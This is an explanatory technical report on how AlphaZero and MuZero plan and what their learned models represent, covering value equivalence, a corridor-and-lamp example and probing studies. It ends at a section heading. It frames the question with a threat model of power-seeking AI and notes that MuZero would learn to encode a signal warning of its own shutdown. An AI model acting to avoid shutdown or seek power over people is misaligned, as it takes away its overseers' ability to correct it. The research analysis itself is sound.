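# What MuZero and AlphaZero represent of the world and of themselves

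## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose their moves

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind built in the late 2010s. Both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score better. Both also plan, working through hundreds of imagined continuations before each move. They descend from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Hassabis recounts how AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. MuZero, which came later, learned to play without being given the rules.

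*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out which kinds of system might seek power over people. One condition is agentic planning, meaning that a system uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith counts MuZero and AlphaZero as meeting this condition, but not thermostats. Another condition is strategic awareness, which means roughly that those models cover the effects of gaining power over people. He says AlphaGo lacks it because "its models are limited to the Go board". This claim appears in a parenthesis, without argument, and he does not say whether it also applies to AlphaZero or MuZero. He may be right, but that leaves open what is in a model that supports better Go than any human plays, and why it stops where it does. To answer this, we first need to identify which part of each program is the model.

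### The basic terms, on one chess position

In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a queen on e2, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b6, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Material is level, but White is to move and can force checkmate. White's queen moves to e8 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with the rook. White's rook then recaptures on e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

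The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, namely the board, the rules and the opponent. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment, here the arrangement of the pieces and some recent history. An *action* is a move, and an *episode* is one complete game. After each action the environment returns a number called the *reward*. In chess the reward is 0 until the last move, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

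A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A beginner's policy would give almost no probability to sacrificing the queen on e8. The *value* of a situation is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent expects from it. Value depends on the agent's policy. White's value here is +1 with good play, but it should be much nearer to zero if White will never find the queen move.

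DeepMind's programs apply no discount in board games, so value is the expected result of the game. In the Atari video games that MuZero also plays, it can score points throughout the episode, and the discount is 0.997 per step, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.74 of a point now.

### AlphaZero searches with the real rules

Chess programs have long had two parts, a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores the positions the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero keeps both parts but learns its own evaluation function, whereas human experts wrote and tuned the earlier ones.

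Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the learned part as one neural network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The input $s$ is the position, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy prior, the network's guess at good actions before search refines it. In chess, it spreads probability over 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The output $v$ is an estimate of the game's result. In chess, the network's only input is a set of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Most of them mark where each side's pieces of each type stand over the last eight positions. The rest hold the player's colour, castling rights, repetitions and two move counters. The program always turns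 the board to face the player about to move.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by repeatedly extending the most promising imagined sequences of actions. Each extension is called a *simulation*, and AlphaZero ran 800 of them per move during training. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that the search has already explored, choosing the highest-scoring move at each point. AlphaZero's search works similarly to MuZero's. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, gives each possible move $a$ the following score, shown here in simplified notation.

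$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + w\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}, \qquad w = 1.25 + \log\frac{n+19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

$Q_a$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and $P_a$ is the move's policy prior. The search has tried this move $n_a$ times, and all the moves from the same situation $n$ times in total. At 800 visits the logarithm adds only about 0.04, so $w$ stays close to 1.25. Everything after $Q_a$ is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits.

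Suppose the network gives the queen move to e8 a prior of just 0.02. After 100 simulations on other moves its bonus is 0.25, and after 800 it would be 0.73, so the search becomes more likely to try the move the longer it goes unvisited. (During training, the program also adds random noise to the priors at the current position to encourage the search to try such moves.) When a simulation does try it, ordinary code that implements the rules of chess produces the position with the queen on e8. The network evaluates that position, perhaps badly, since the queen is about to be captured. Later simulations continue with rook takes queen, rook takes rook. The rules code then detects checkmate and supplies the exact result, so the search doesn't use a network estimate for that position. The search averages this win into the $Q$ of every White move on the path and starts to spend most of its remaining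 visits on the queen move.

AlphaZero turns the visit counts at the current position into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In training it picks its move at random according to them, and in matches it simply plays the most visited move. It plays both sides of every training game itself. When a game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the weights to shrink this error for the positions in it:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

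The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy prior towards the search's visit counts, and the third keeps the weights small. Much of the improvement comes from the second term. Search finds better moves than the raw network, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better guesses. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a paper on planning under time pressure, calls this loop by its usual name, expert iteration.

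AlphaZero doesn't have to learn what a move does to the board, because it is given the rules. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, its search uses them to produce the next position, limit the choice to legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. Whether AlphaZero has a "world model" depends on what the term means, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, finds that the field uses it inconsistently. Some researchers mean an explicit model of how the environment changes, which a program can run forward. Others mean any internal representation that captures predictive regularities. In the first sense, AlphaZero has a perfect world model of chess written by programmers.

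The rest of this report therefore looks for what AlphaZero represents inside its network. The DeepMind paper on the sorting program AlphaDev, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, divides the AlphaZero network into two parts. The first turns the position into a vector of numbers, and the second computes the policy and the value from that vector. Any knowledge of pins, threats or king safety has to be somewhere in that vector or in the layers before or after it.

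### MuZero searches with a model it has learned

MuZero removes the rules code from the search and puts a third learned function in its place. Schrittwieser and colleagues define the three like this:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a *latent state* $s^0$, a vector of numbers that represents a situation during planning. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an imagined action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value, the same two outputs that AlphaZero's network produces. Superscripts count imagined moves, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three of them.

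In the chess position above, $h$ receives the last 100 board positions, while AlphaZero's network receives eight. The longer history lets MuZero predict draws correctly. $h$ turns this input into a latent state of 256 grids the size of the board, or 16,384 numbers in total. Before the search begins, the program looks up which moves are legal in the real position and rules out the others.

When a simulation tries the queen move, $g$ receives $s^0$ and a code for "from e2 to e8" and returns $s^1$. This new state consists of 16,384 numbers, not a board with a queen on e8, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". If training has gone well, $f$ will compute a policy from $s^1$ with nearly all its weight on the rook capture. The search doesn't enforce this, because MuZero has no list of legal moves below the current position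 in the search tree and so doesn't rule out replies that ignore the check. In practice, the network quickly learns to give no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

MuZero's search also receives no signal that checkmate has occurred. After the second capture, the search takes its value from $f$, as it does everywhere else, and it may continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay at a win however far the search continues. Otherwise, MuZero chooses its move as AlphaZero does. It runs 800 simulations, counts the visits to each move, and samples a move from those counts. The search also returns an estimate of the position's value, $\nu_t$.

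The finished game goes into a store of the most recent million. Some time later the training process draws the same position out of the store, together with the moves that the players really made after it. It runs $h$ once, on the observations up to that position, and then runs $g$ forward $K = 5$ times on the real moves. The later boards never go in. At each of the six points, the starting position and the five imagined steps, training compares the model's predictions with targets:

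$$L_t = c\,\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[E_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}) + E_{\text{value}}(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + E_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k, u_{t+k})\Big]$$

Each $E$ measures how far its first argument, a prediction, is from its second, the target. The term in front of the sum again keeps the weights small. The targets come from different sources.

| Prediction | Target in chess, shogi and Go | Target in Atari |
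|---|---|---|
| Policy $\mathbf{p}_t^k$ | Visit counts $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}$ from the search at the real position $k$ moves later | The same, from a smaller search |
| Value $v_t^k$ | The final result of the game | The next ten rewards plus the search's own value estimate after them, all discounted |
| Reward $r_t^k$ | None: the term drops out | The reward $u_{t+k}$ that the game actually gave |

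The Atari value target is $z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9}u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$, with $\gamma = 0.997$. The estimate $\nu_{t+10}$ replaces the rewards from the rest of the episode, because an Atari game can last half an hour and waiting for the final score would be slow.

In the example the game ends after three moves, so the last two imagined steps come after checkmate. The value target is a White win at every step, and the policy target at $k=1$ is Black's forced capture. A single calculation then adjusts $f$, $g$ and $h$ together, so an error in the value predicted five moves ahead can change how $h$ encodes the current position.

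In board games, this loss has no reward term, so MuZero trains on the same two kinds of error as AlphaZero, errors in predicting the game's result and errors in predicting the search's visit counts, repeated along a chain of imagined moves. No term compares $s^1$ with the board after the queen move. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of MuZero-style learning in simple control problems, describes this way of learning latent dynamics as implicit. The model learns to track what happens next only because later values and actions depend on it. The design aims for value equivalence, which means that the model must yield the same values as the environment but can differ from it in every other way.

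The agent also generates much of its own training signal. Its search produces the policy targets, and in Atari its value estimate stands in for the later rewards in the value target. Only the rewards and the final results come from outside the agent.

### The results of 2017 and 2019, and the family since

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, with the same architecture and almost the same settings. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess engine, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against it. It did this while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which is good evidence that the learned policy prior is effective at picking out the moves worth examining.

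MuZero used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, while using a smaller network to evaluate each position. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. Scores varied widely between games, and MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

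Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how well the learned model supported longer searches. In Go, they raised the thinking time from about 0.1 seconds, as used in training, to ten seconds. MuZero kept improving in step with AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator, even though MuZero's model was trained to predict no more than five steps ahead. In Atari, gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior without planning. The researchers suspect that the Atari models were less accurate. Whatever the reason, a high Atari score is weak evidence of a good model, because so much of the skill can come from the prior.

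Both sets of results are now dated. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* project page describes a learning rule, discovered by automated search rather than by a researcher, that matches or beats the state of the art on a range of benchmarks.

Researchers have applied AlphaZero's method well beyond board games, mostly by recasting other problems as games. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaTensor, describes a game whose "board" is a three-dimensional block of numbers. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block and loses the player one point, and the player wins by reaching all zeros in as few moves as possible. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He adds that the latest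 Gemini models, Google's general-purpose AI systems, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

Researchers have continued to extend MuZero. The writer Gwern Branwen's *‘MuZero’ directory* lists two versions from 2022, one for environments with chance events (Stochastic MuZero) and one that controls the bit rate in video compression. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, which rebuilds the design around a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trains a single model on many tasks at once. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divides the latent state into slots, one for each object in the scene. It also adds a fourth error term to the original MuZero's three, for predicting the next state.

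## What predicting reward, value and policy keeps and discards

MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, so its model can be wrong about the world in any way that leaves those predictions correct. How much it can get wrong depends on the environment and the reward. We can easily work this out exactly for a very small environment.

### A corridor and a lamp

In a simple example, an agent is in a corridor of five cells in a row. On each step it moves left, waits or moves right. Stepping from cell 4 into cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. Once the agent reaches cell 5, it stays there. The discount is 0.9 per step. The agent's camera also shows, through a doorway, a lamp in the room of the operator, the person running the agent. On each step the lamp switches between on and off with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does. A full description needs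 both the agent's position and whether the lamp is on, so there are ten states.

If the agent always moves right, the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with the lamp on or off. The standard tool for computing such values is the *Bellman operator*. For a policy $\pi$, it takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and returns a new function:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

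Here $A$ is an action drawn from the policy in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount, $S'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random. The new number for a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted old number for the next state. Repeating this update from any starting function converges to the policy's true values.

If all values start at zero, the first application gives 1 in cell 4. The second gives cell 3 a value of 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.9, where 0.7 and 0.3 are the chances that the lamp stays as it is or switches. Both chances multiply the same number, so they don't affect the result, and the same is true of every later application. A model with five states and no lamp therefore gives exactly the right values for this policy and for every other policy that ignores the lamp.

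A model without the lamp can fail to predict the value of a policy that reacts to it. If the agent moves right only while the lamp is on and otherwise waits, the policy's value from cell 4 is 1 with the lamp on and 0.73 with it off, and the model can't reproduce that difference. This doesn't hurt the agent's performance here, because the best policy is always to move right, and the agent can find it using the model without the lamp.

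If the reward is changed so that entering cell 5 gives 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, moving right from cell 4 is worth 1 or 0 depending on the lamp. The model without the lamp must give both cases the same value, which is at best 0.5 because the lamp is on half the time. The agent also plans badly with this model, because waiting one step before moving appears to be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It therefore moves at once and averages 0.5. An agent whose model includes the lamp waits until it is on and averages 0.86 from cell 4.

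In the second corridor, errors in predicted value would train MuZero to encode the lamp because it carries information about later rewards, even if the lamp isn't valuable in itself. For the same reason, MuZero would learn to encode a lamp warning of a shutdown that would reduce later rewards.

### Which models count as equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A model, for them, is a reward function together with a rule for how states follow one another. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to those two sets, if its Bellman operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ always gives the same result as the environment's:

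$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Each pairing of a policy with a function is a test the model must pass, so adding to either set can only shrink the class of acceptable models or leave it unchanged. The functions don't have to be values of anything. For example, one could be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. In cell 2, applying the true operator to this function once gives 0.63 if the lamp is on now and 0.27 if it is off. The lampless model has only one number for cell 2, so it fails the test. If $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, only a perfect model passes every test.

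Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the class shrinks. In an environment with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a known reward, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions in which the transition rule can vary. The corridor's full transition table has 270 free numbers. With three policies (always left, always wait, always right) and five functions that each pick out one cell, the bound is 10 × (30 − 15) = 150. The lamp's behaviour is still unconstrained, because none of these functions distinguishes lamp-on from lamp-off. With the same three policies and ten independent functions, the bound is zero.

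An imperfect model can be worth accepting because a model's capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues restricted the complexity of models in small tasks, such as navigating four rooms or balancing a pole, and trained them either for value equivalence or to fit the observed transitions. The models trained for value equivalence mostly led to better policies, especially when the restrictions were tight.

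*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosened the definition by keeping only the functions that are true values of some policy. A model is *proper value equivalent* with respect to $\Pi$ if every policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment. This excludes the lamp-on function, because no policy in the corridor has those values. Many different models can satisfy this definition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In one of the paper's examples, agents in a model of the four-rooms grid often move diagonally, which isn't allowed in the real grid, but the errors cancel out and the model still gives every policy its correct value.

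They also prove a general version of the lamp case. Suppose the state splits into two parts and, for every policy in $\Pi$, the value depends only on the first. A model can then give the second part any behaviour and still be proper value equivalent. Because the condition must hold for every policy in $\Pi$, $\Pi$ can't contain policies that react to the lamp.

### How MuZero's loss relates to the definition

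MuZero's loss doesn't mention Bellman operators, but Grimm and colleagues connect it to proper value equivalence through a simplified version. In the notation used for MuZero above, this is

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[(z_{t+k} - v_t^k)^2 + (u_{t+k} - r_t^k)^2\Big]$$

where $z$ and $u$ are the value and reward targets, and $v$ and $r$ are the model's predictions. They show that, for some constant $C$,

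$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s_t)\big] \;\ge\; \big\|\,v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi\,\big\|^2$$

The right-hand side measures how much $K$ applications of the model's Bellman operator change the true values $v_\pi$ of the agent's current policy. If the model is proper value equivalent for that policy, the values don't change, so a low loss means that the model is close to proper value equivalence.

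The proof has two main steps. First, because individual returns scatter around their average, the average squared error on individual returns is at least as large as the squared error of the averages. The loss therefore limits how far the model's average predictions can be from the true averages. Second, the targets rely on the network's own value estimates, which may be wrong. The loss also measures how consistent these estimates are with the rewards that follow, and because later rewards are discounted, this consistency limits how wrong the estimates can be.

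To reach this result, the researchers dropped the policy term, used squared errors throughout (MuZero uses a different error measure in Atari), and treated the search's value estimates as equal to the network's. They also assumed that the worst value error in any state is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error in the states the agent visits.

The result covers only the agent's current policy. Their guarantee that planning in the model gives an optimal policy needs equivalence for all deterministic policies, which is far more than MuZero's training enforces. This matters for search, which is useful largely because it tries moves that the current policy would rarely make. To narrow the gap, they gave MuZero extra targets from the values of its own past policies, which improved its median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

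Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that minimising this kind of loss leads to the right model if the model is deterministic, as the original MuZero's dynamics function is. If the model draws its next state at random, the loss contains an extra term for the spread of its value predictions. Training then favours models with too little randomness, even when the environment is random.

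They also proved that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can predict the right average value one step ahead in a random environment. If a step leads to a value of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the model can move to a latent state with a value of 0.5. That is the correct average, but the latent state corresponds to neither possible outcome.

### The targets set a minimum

Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that nothing requires MuZero's latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, and that it is free to represent whatever helps prediction. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) goes further, presenting MuZero as showing that "a model can succeed at control while discarding observation-level detail". MuZero's success shows that its training doesn't have to require such detail, but the loss doesn't determine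 whether the trained network discards it.

Imagine two networks trained in the first corridor that make identical predictions, but one also has a number in its latent state that tracks the lamp. Their prediction errors are the same, so the only part of the loss that might slightly favour the network that doesn't track the lamp is the penalty on large weights. The latent state is also unlikely to be too small to include the lamp, at least if it is as large as the one MuZero uses for chess. The representation function $h$ receives the camera image with the lamp in it, and some trace of the lamp could easily survive because no training signal removes it.

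Such leftovers are more likely in the first latent state, $s^0$, than in later ones. The dynamics function $g$ computes $s^1$ to $s^5$ without seeing any new images, and no target trains it to predict whether the lamp will switch. So a network might retain the lamp's current state by accident without modelling how the lamp behaves. Only measurements on trained agents can show how much this happens.

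Recent evidence supports the claim that planning can work without accurate prediction of states. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained a planner on recorded data to reach arbitrary goals in simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Its latent states had one training target, a number that depended only on how many steps remained before the goal. An imagined latent state therefore had to be at the right distance from the goal, but didn't have to match the encoding of the actual next state.

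VPFlow succeeded 63.2% of the time on average across 17 datasets in which the agent receives the state directly, compared with 32.9% for the strongest baselines without a hierarchy of policies. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. VPFlow's error in predicting the next latent state was orders of magnitude larger than that of models trained to predict it, and when Hu and Xu added state prediction to the training, both the error and the success rate fell. This is good evidence about what planning needs but weaker evidence about what the latent states contain, because a predicted vector can be far from the encoder's vector and still hold much of the same information.

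Value targets aren't always enough in practice. In simulated humanoid control, Voelcker and colleagues got non-trivial performance from a value-trained model only after adding a second loss, which pulls the predicted latent state towards the encoding of the next observation. Several successors to MuZero use auxiliary losses of this kind. In those agents, the dynamics function has to predict anything the encoder keeps, including a lamp.

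### When values determine the dynamics

In some conditions, values constrain a model very tightly, although the constraint has looked loose so far. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when the rules of an environment can be worked out from an agent's values. They use *Q-values*, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

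Their example of failure is a maze with no randomness and a reward of 1 at the goal. The best achievable value of a state is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal. The Q-values determine distances to the goal, and so show whether an action brings the agent closer, but they don't determine the maze's layout. If two places are equally far from the goal, the Q-values can't show which of them an action leads to.

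To see what would close the gap, give each state a landing value $M(s') = r(s') + \gamma V(s')$, the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of being there. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s')$$

where $P$ is the unknown probability of each next state. Without randomness the sum has a single term, so $Q(s,a)$ is simply the landing value of the next state. If every state has a different landing value, that number identifies the state like a fingerprint. The corridor without its lamp works this way. Under the policy of always moving right, cells 1 to 5 have landing values of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A Q-value of 0.81 for moving right from cell 2 can only mean that the agent lands in cell 3.

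Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite deterministic environments a single goal is enough for almost every reward function. Two states have the same landing value only if the rewards satisfy an exact equation, and randomly chosen rewards have zero probability of satisfying it. Adding a little random noise to each state's reward therefore gives every state a different landing value.

The condition "almost every" is important here because a randomly perturbed reward gives a different number to every state, including cell 3 with the lamp on and cell 3 with the lamp off. The lamp can then be recovered because it slightly affects the reward. Under the first corridor's reward the two states tie, and further goals that ignore the lamp don't help distinguish them if the agent's policies ignore it too. Rewards that people design often have many such ties. Chess gives no reward until the game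 ends, and under perfect play every position has one of only three values, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the rules of chess can be recovered from its values.

The agent needs more goals when its actions have random outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to three states with landing values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and its Q-value is 0.5. The action might always lead to the middle state, or it might lead to the first or the last with equal chance. Both cases give the same average, so the Q-value can't distinguish them. Each additional goal supplies another set of landing values and so another equation for the transition probabilities. In general, the agent needs at least as many goals as there are states, but if each action has only $N$ possible destinations and these are known, $N-1$ goals suffice for almost all rewards. Letcher and colleagues also show that using many policies or discount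 factors with a single goal can't generally replace using several goals.

The experiments used a procedure called P-learning, which holds an agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the Bellman equation holds. In a four-rooms grid, near-perfect recovery of the model took one goal when moves were deterministic, four when a random wind pushed the agent about, and 20 when it could teleport. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, an agent trained on only four target positions for its fingertip had rather inaccurate Q-values, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching a given joint velocity, a task the agent had never trained on.

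This is consistent with the lamp example. Velocity never appears in the arm's reward, but it affects the values because it determines where the fingertip will be next. The lamp affects neither the reward nor the values. A variable that isn't part of the reward can still affect the values, as long as some chain of cause and effect connects it to the reward.

The result is also about the value function as a whole. P-learning is given the full state, including velocities, and combines Q-values from many states and actions. Being able to reconstruct the dynamics from all these values doesn't mean that any single latent state contains the dynamics, or that the agent uses them. Letcher and colleagues also note that they don't cover environments the agent sees only in part, and that they haven't tested P-learning on very large finite environments, which would include chess and Go.

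### What a value target puts into a latent state

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied the latent state directly and split the question of what a model represents into three parts. *Reachability* is whether what the model receives in training, such as observations, histories or prediction targets, is enough to identify a piece of information. *Admission* is whether a probe, a small predictor trained on the network's internal activations, can recover that information from the trained latent state. *Assignment* is which route carries the information when it could have arrived by several.

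No latent state can represent a lamp that is out of the camera's view and has no effect on anything the agent receives. The lamp in the doorway does affect the images, so a latent state could represent it. Whether training leads to this has to be tested.

For the main experiment, Vakalis built an environment with four slowly changing hidden variables that together determine everything the task requires. A fixed transformation turned these variables and a much more conspicuous distractor into an image. Vakalis added a value target to a model in the style of DreamerV3, an agent whose world model learns partly by reconstructing its observations, then measured how well a linear probe could recover the four variables from the latent state. The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe's predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.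 A linear readout of the images scored about 0.85, so the information was available to the model.

| Training target | Probe's $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| One number, a fixed mixture of the four variables | 0.10 for all four variables, 0.49 for the mixture itself |
| All four variables | 0.77 for all four variables |
| One number that follows the distractor | 0.87 for the distractor |

When the single number was the target, the latent state held a fair amount of information about that number and little about the rest of the task. The two low figures are consistent with each other. If the variables vary equally, a probe that recovers one direction out of four at 0.49, and nothing of the other three, should score about 0.12 overall. The last row is a check that the value target can put information into the latent state at all.

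The comparison between 0.10 and 0.765 (rounded in the table) is not fully controlled, because the two targets also differed in how the network encoded and predicted them. In a second experiment, Vakalis kept everything else fixed while increasing the number of independent quantities in the target from one to four, and the number of variables the probe could recover also rose from one to four. Giving more weight to a single quantity didn't let the probe recover a second variable. Shuffling the targets between examples, so that they no longer matched the images, removed the effect.

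In a control task where each observation showed all four variables, reconstruction alone put them all into the latent state, and adding a value target made no difference. In another environment, the latent state left out a variable that the model could infer only by accumulating evidence over time. Inferring it would have improved the model's main training loss by about 0.3%. Training the model to predict the variable directly put it into the latent state, though one of the two training runs needed a heavier weight on that target.

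These environments are small and artificial, built so that the experimenter knows exactly which variables matter. The value result also depends on forcing the prediction to read from one part of the model's state. Vakalis did this because, in earlier runs with a related target, the network had met its target through another part and left the distractor in the part under study. The probes are linear, and a variable counts as admitted only above a threshold, so a low score doesn't mean the information is absent.

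The figure of 0.10 doesn't carry over to MuZero, which differs in ways that could raise or lower it. MuZero doesn't reconstruct its observations. In Vakalis's experiments, reconstruction filled the latent states with the distractor, but it also supplied all four variables in the easier task. MuZero's value target also isn't a fixed linear mixture. The result of a chess game depends on the pieces in a complicated way, and Vakalis notes that a nonlinear reward can depend on several directions of the state even though it is a single number.

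MuZero also has a policy target, which Vakalis didn't test. To predict which moves the search will favour in chess, a network needs to represent a good deal about where the pieces are. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues (2020) counted the components of the policy among the functions that MuZero's model has to get right, and suggested that this may explain its strength. The policy target could therefore lead the model to represent much more of the board than the value target alone would. It doesn't lead the model to represent the lamp in the first corridor, because the best move is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

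## What was found inside trained MuZero models

Several research groups have trained MuZero agents and studied what the agents' latent states represent and whether their predictions are accurate. Most groups used small networks and simple games, so their results may not apply to the much larger agents DeepMind trained.

### Imagined states drift away from encoded ones

MuZero can compute a latent state for a situation in two ways. Its representation function $h$ can encode an observation of the situation, or its dynamics function $g$ can start from an earlier latent state and apply the actions in between. The loss has no term that compares the two results.

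*Visualizing MuZero Models* (De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison in MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The agents' latent states had only four or eight numbers, so the researchers could project them into three dimensions and plot them. They found that $h$ had largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although no training target contained it. It had also stretched the grid, so two states with similar positions and velocities could lie far apart if the car needed many steps to get from one to the other.

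The researchers then used $g$ to predict the states of a successful drive, starting from its first state. The predicted states were in a completely different region from $h$'s encodings of the same drive, and this happened repeatedly in different runs.

The drift isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prediction function $f$ can return the right value and policy in both regions. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* describes a simple version of the problem in linear systems, where the predicted total cost depends only on the length of the latent vector, so rotating the vector doesn't change the prediction. If $h$ and $g$ learn from costs no more than one step ahead, they can end up with different rotations, which the algorithm then has to align. Predicting several steps ahead, as MuZero does, should avoid this. The MountainCar agents trained on three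 imagined steps and still drifted, perhaps because a neural network, unlike a linear map, can treat two regions differently.

A blindfold test suggests that a drifting model can still be useful. The agents saw the real state only occasionally and relied on imagined states in between. Every agent still solved MountainCar when it saw the real state once every ten steps. One variant could go 200 steps, the length of a whole episode. Its loss had an extra term that pulled each imagined latent state towards the encoding of the real observation. But de Vries and colleagues ran this test only once per variant. Over ten runs, the extra term sped up learning in MountainCar, but all versions reached the same final score. It gave no clear benefit in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and plain MuZero succeeded about 75% of the time.

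Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the same kind of drift in three newer agents. The closest to MuZero is TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and values without reconstructing images. Unlike MuZero, it also trains its imagined latent states to match the encoded ones. They scored the match with $R^2$, where 100% is a perfect match. On CartPole, ten imagined steps ahead, TD-MPC2 scored 97% when it received positions and velocities directly but only 30% when it received images, though it solved the task in both cases.

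To see how, they removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict reward, value and policy, and planned with the latent dynamics alone. Agents with accurate dynamics did as well as before, but the image-based agents did much worse on CartPole and on a pendulum task. The removed parts had been making up for the inaccurate dynamics. The dynamics were inaccurate partly because a single image doesn't show velocity. When the researchers supplied the true velocities, the match on CartPole rose from 30% to 81%, though the agent's score barely changed. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, they found no correlation between task score and the accuracy of the latent dynamics.

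Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model. They don't conclude that every such model fails.

### The model is most accurate near the agent's own behaviour

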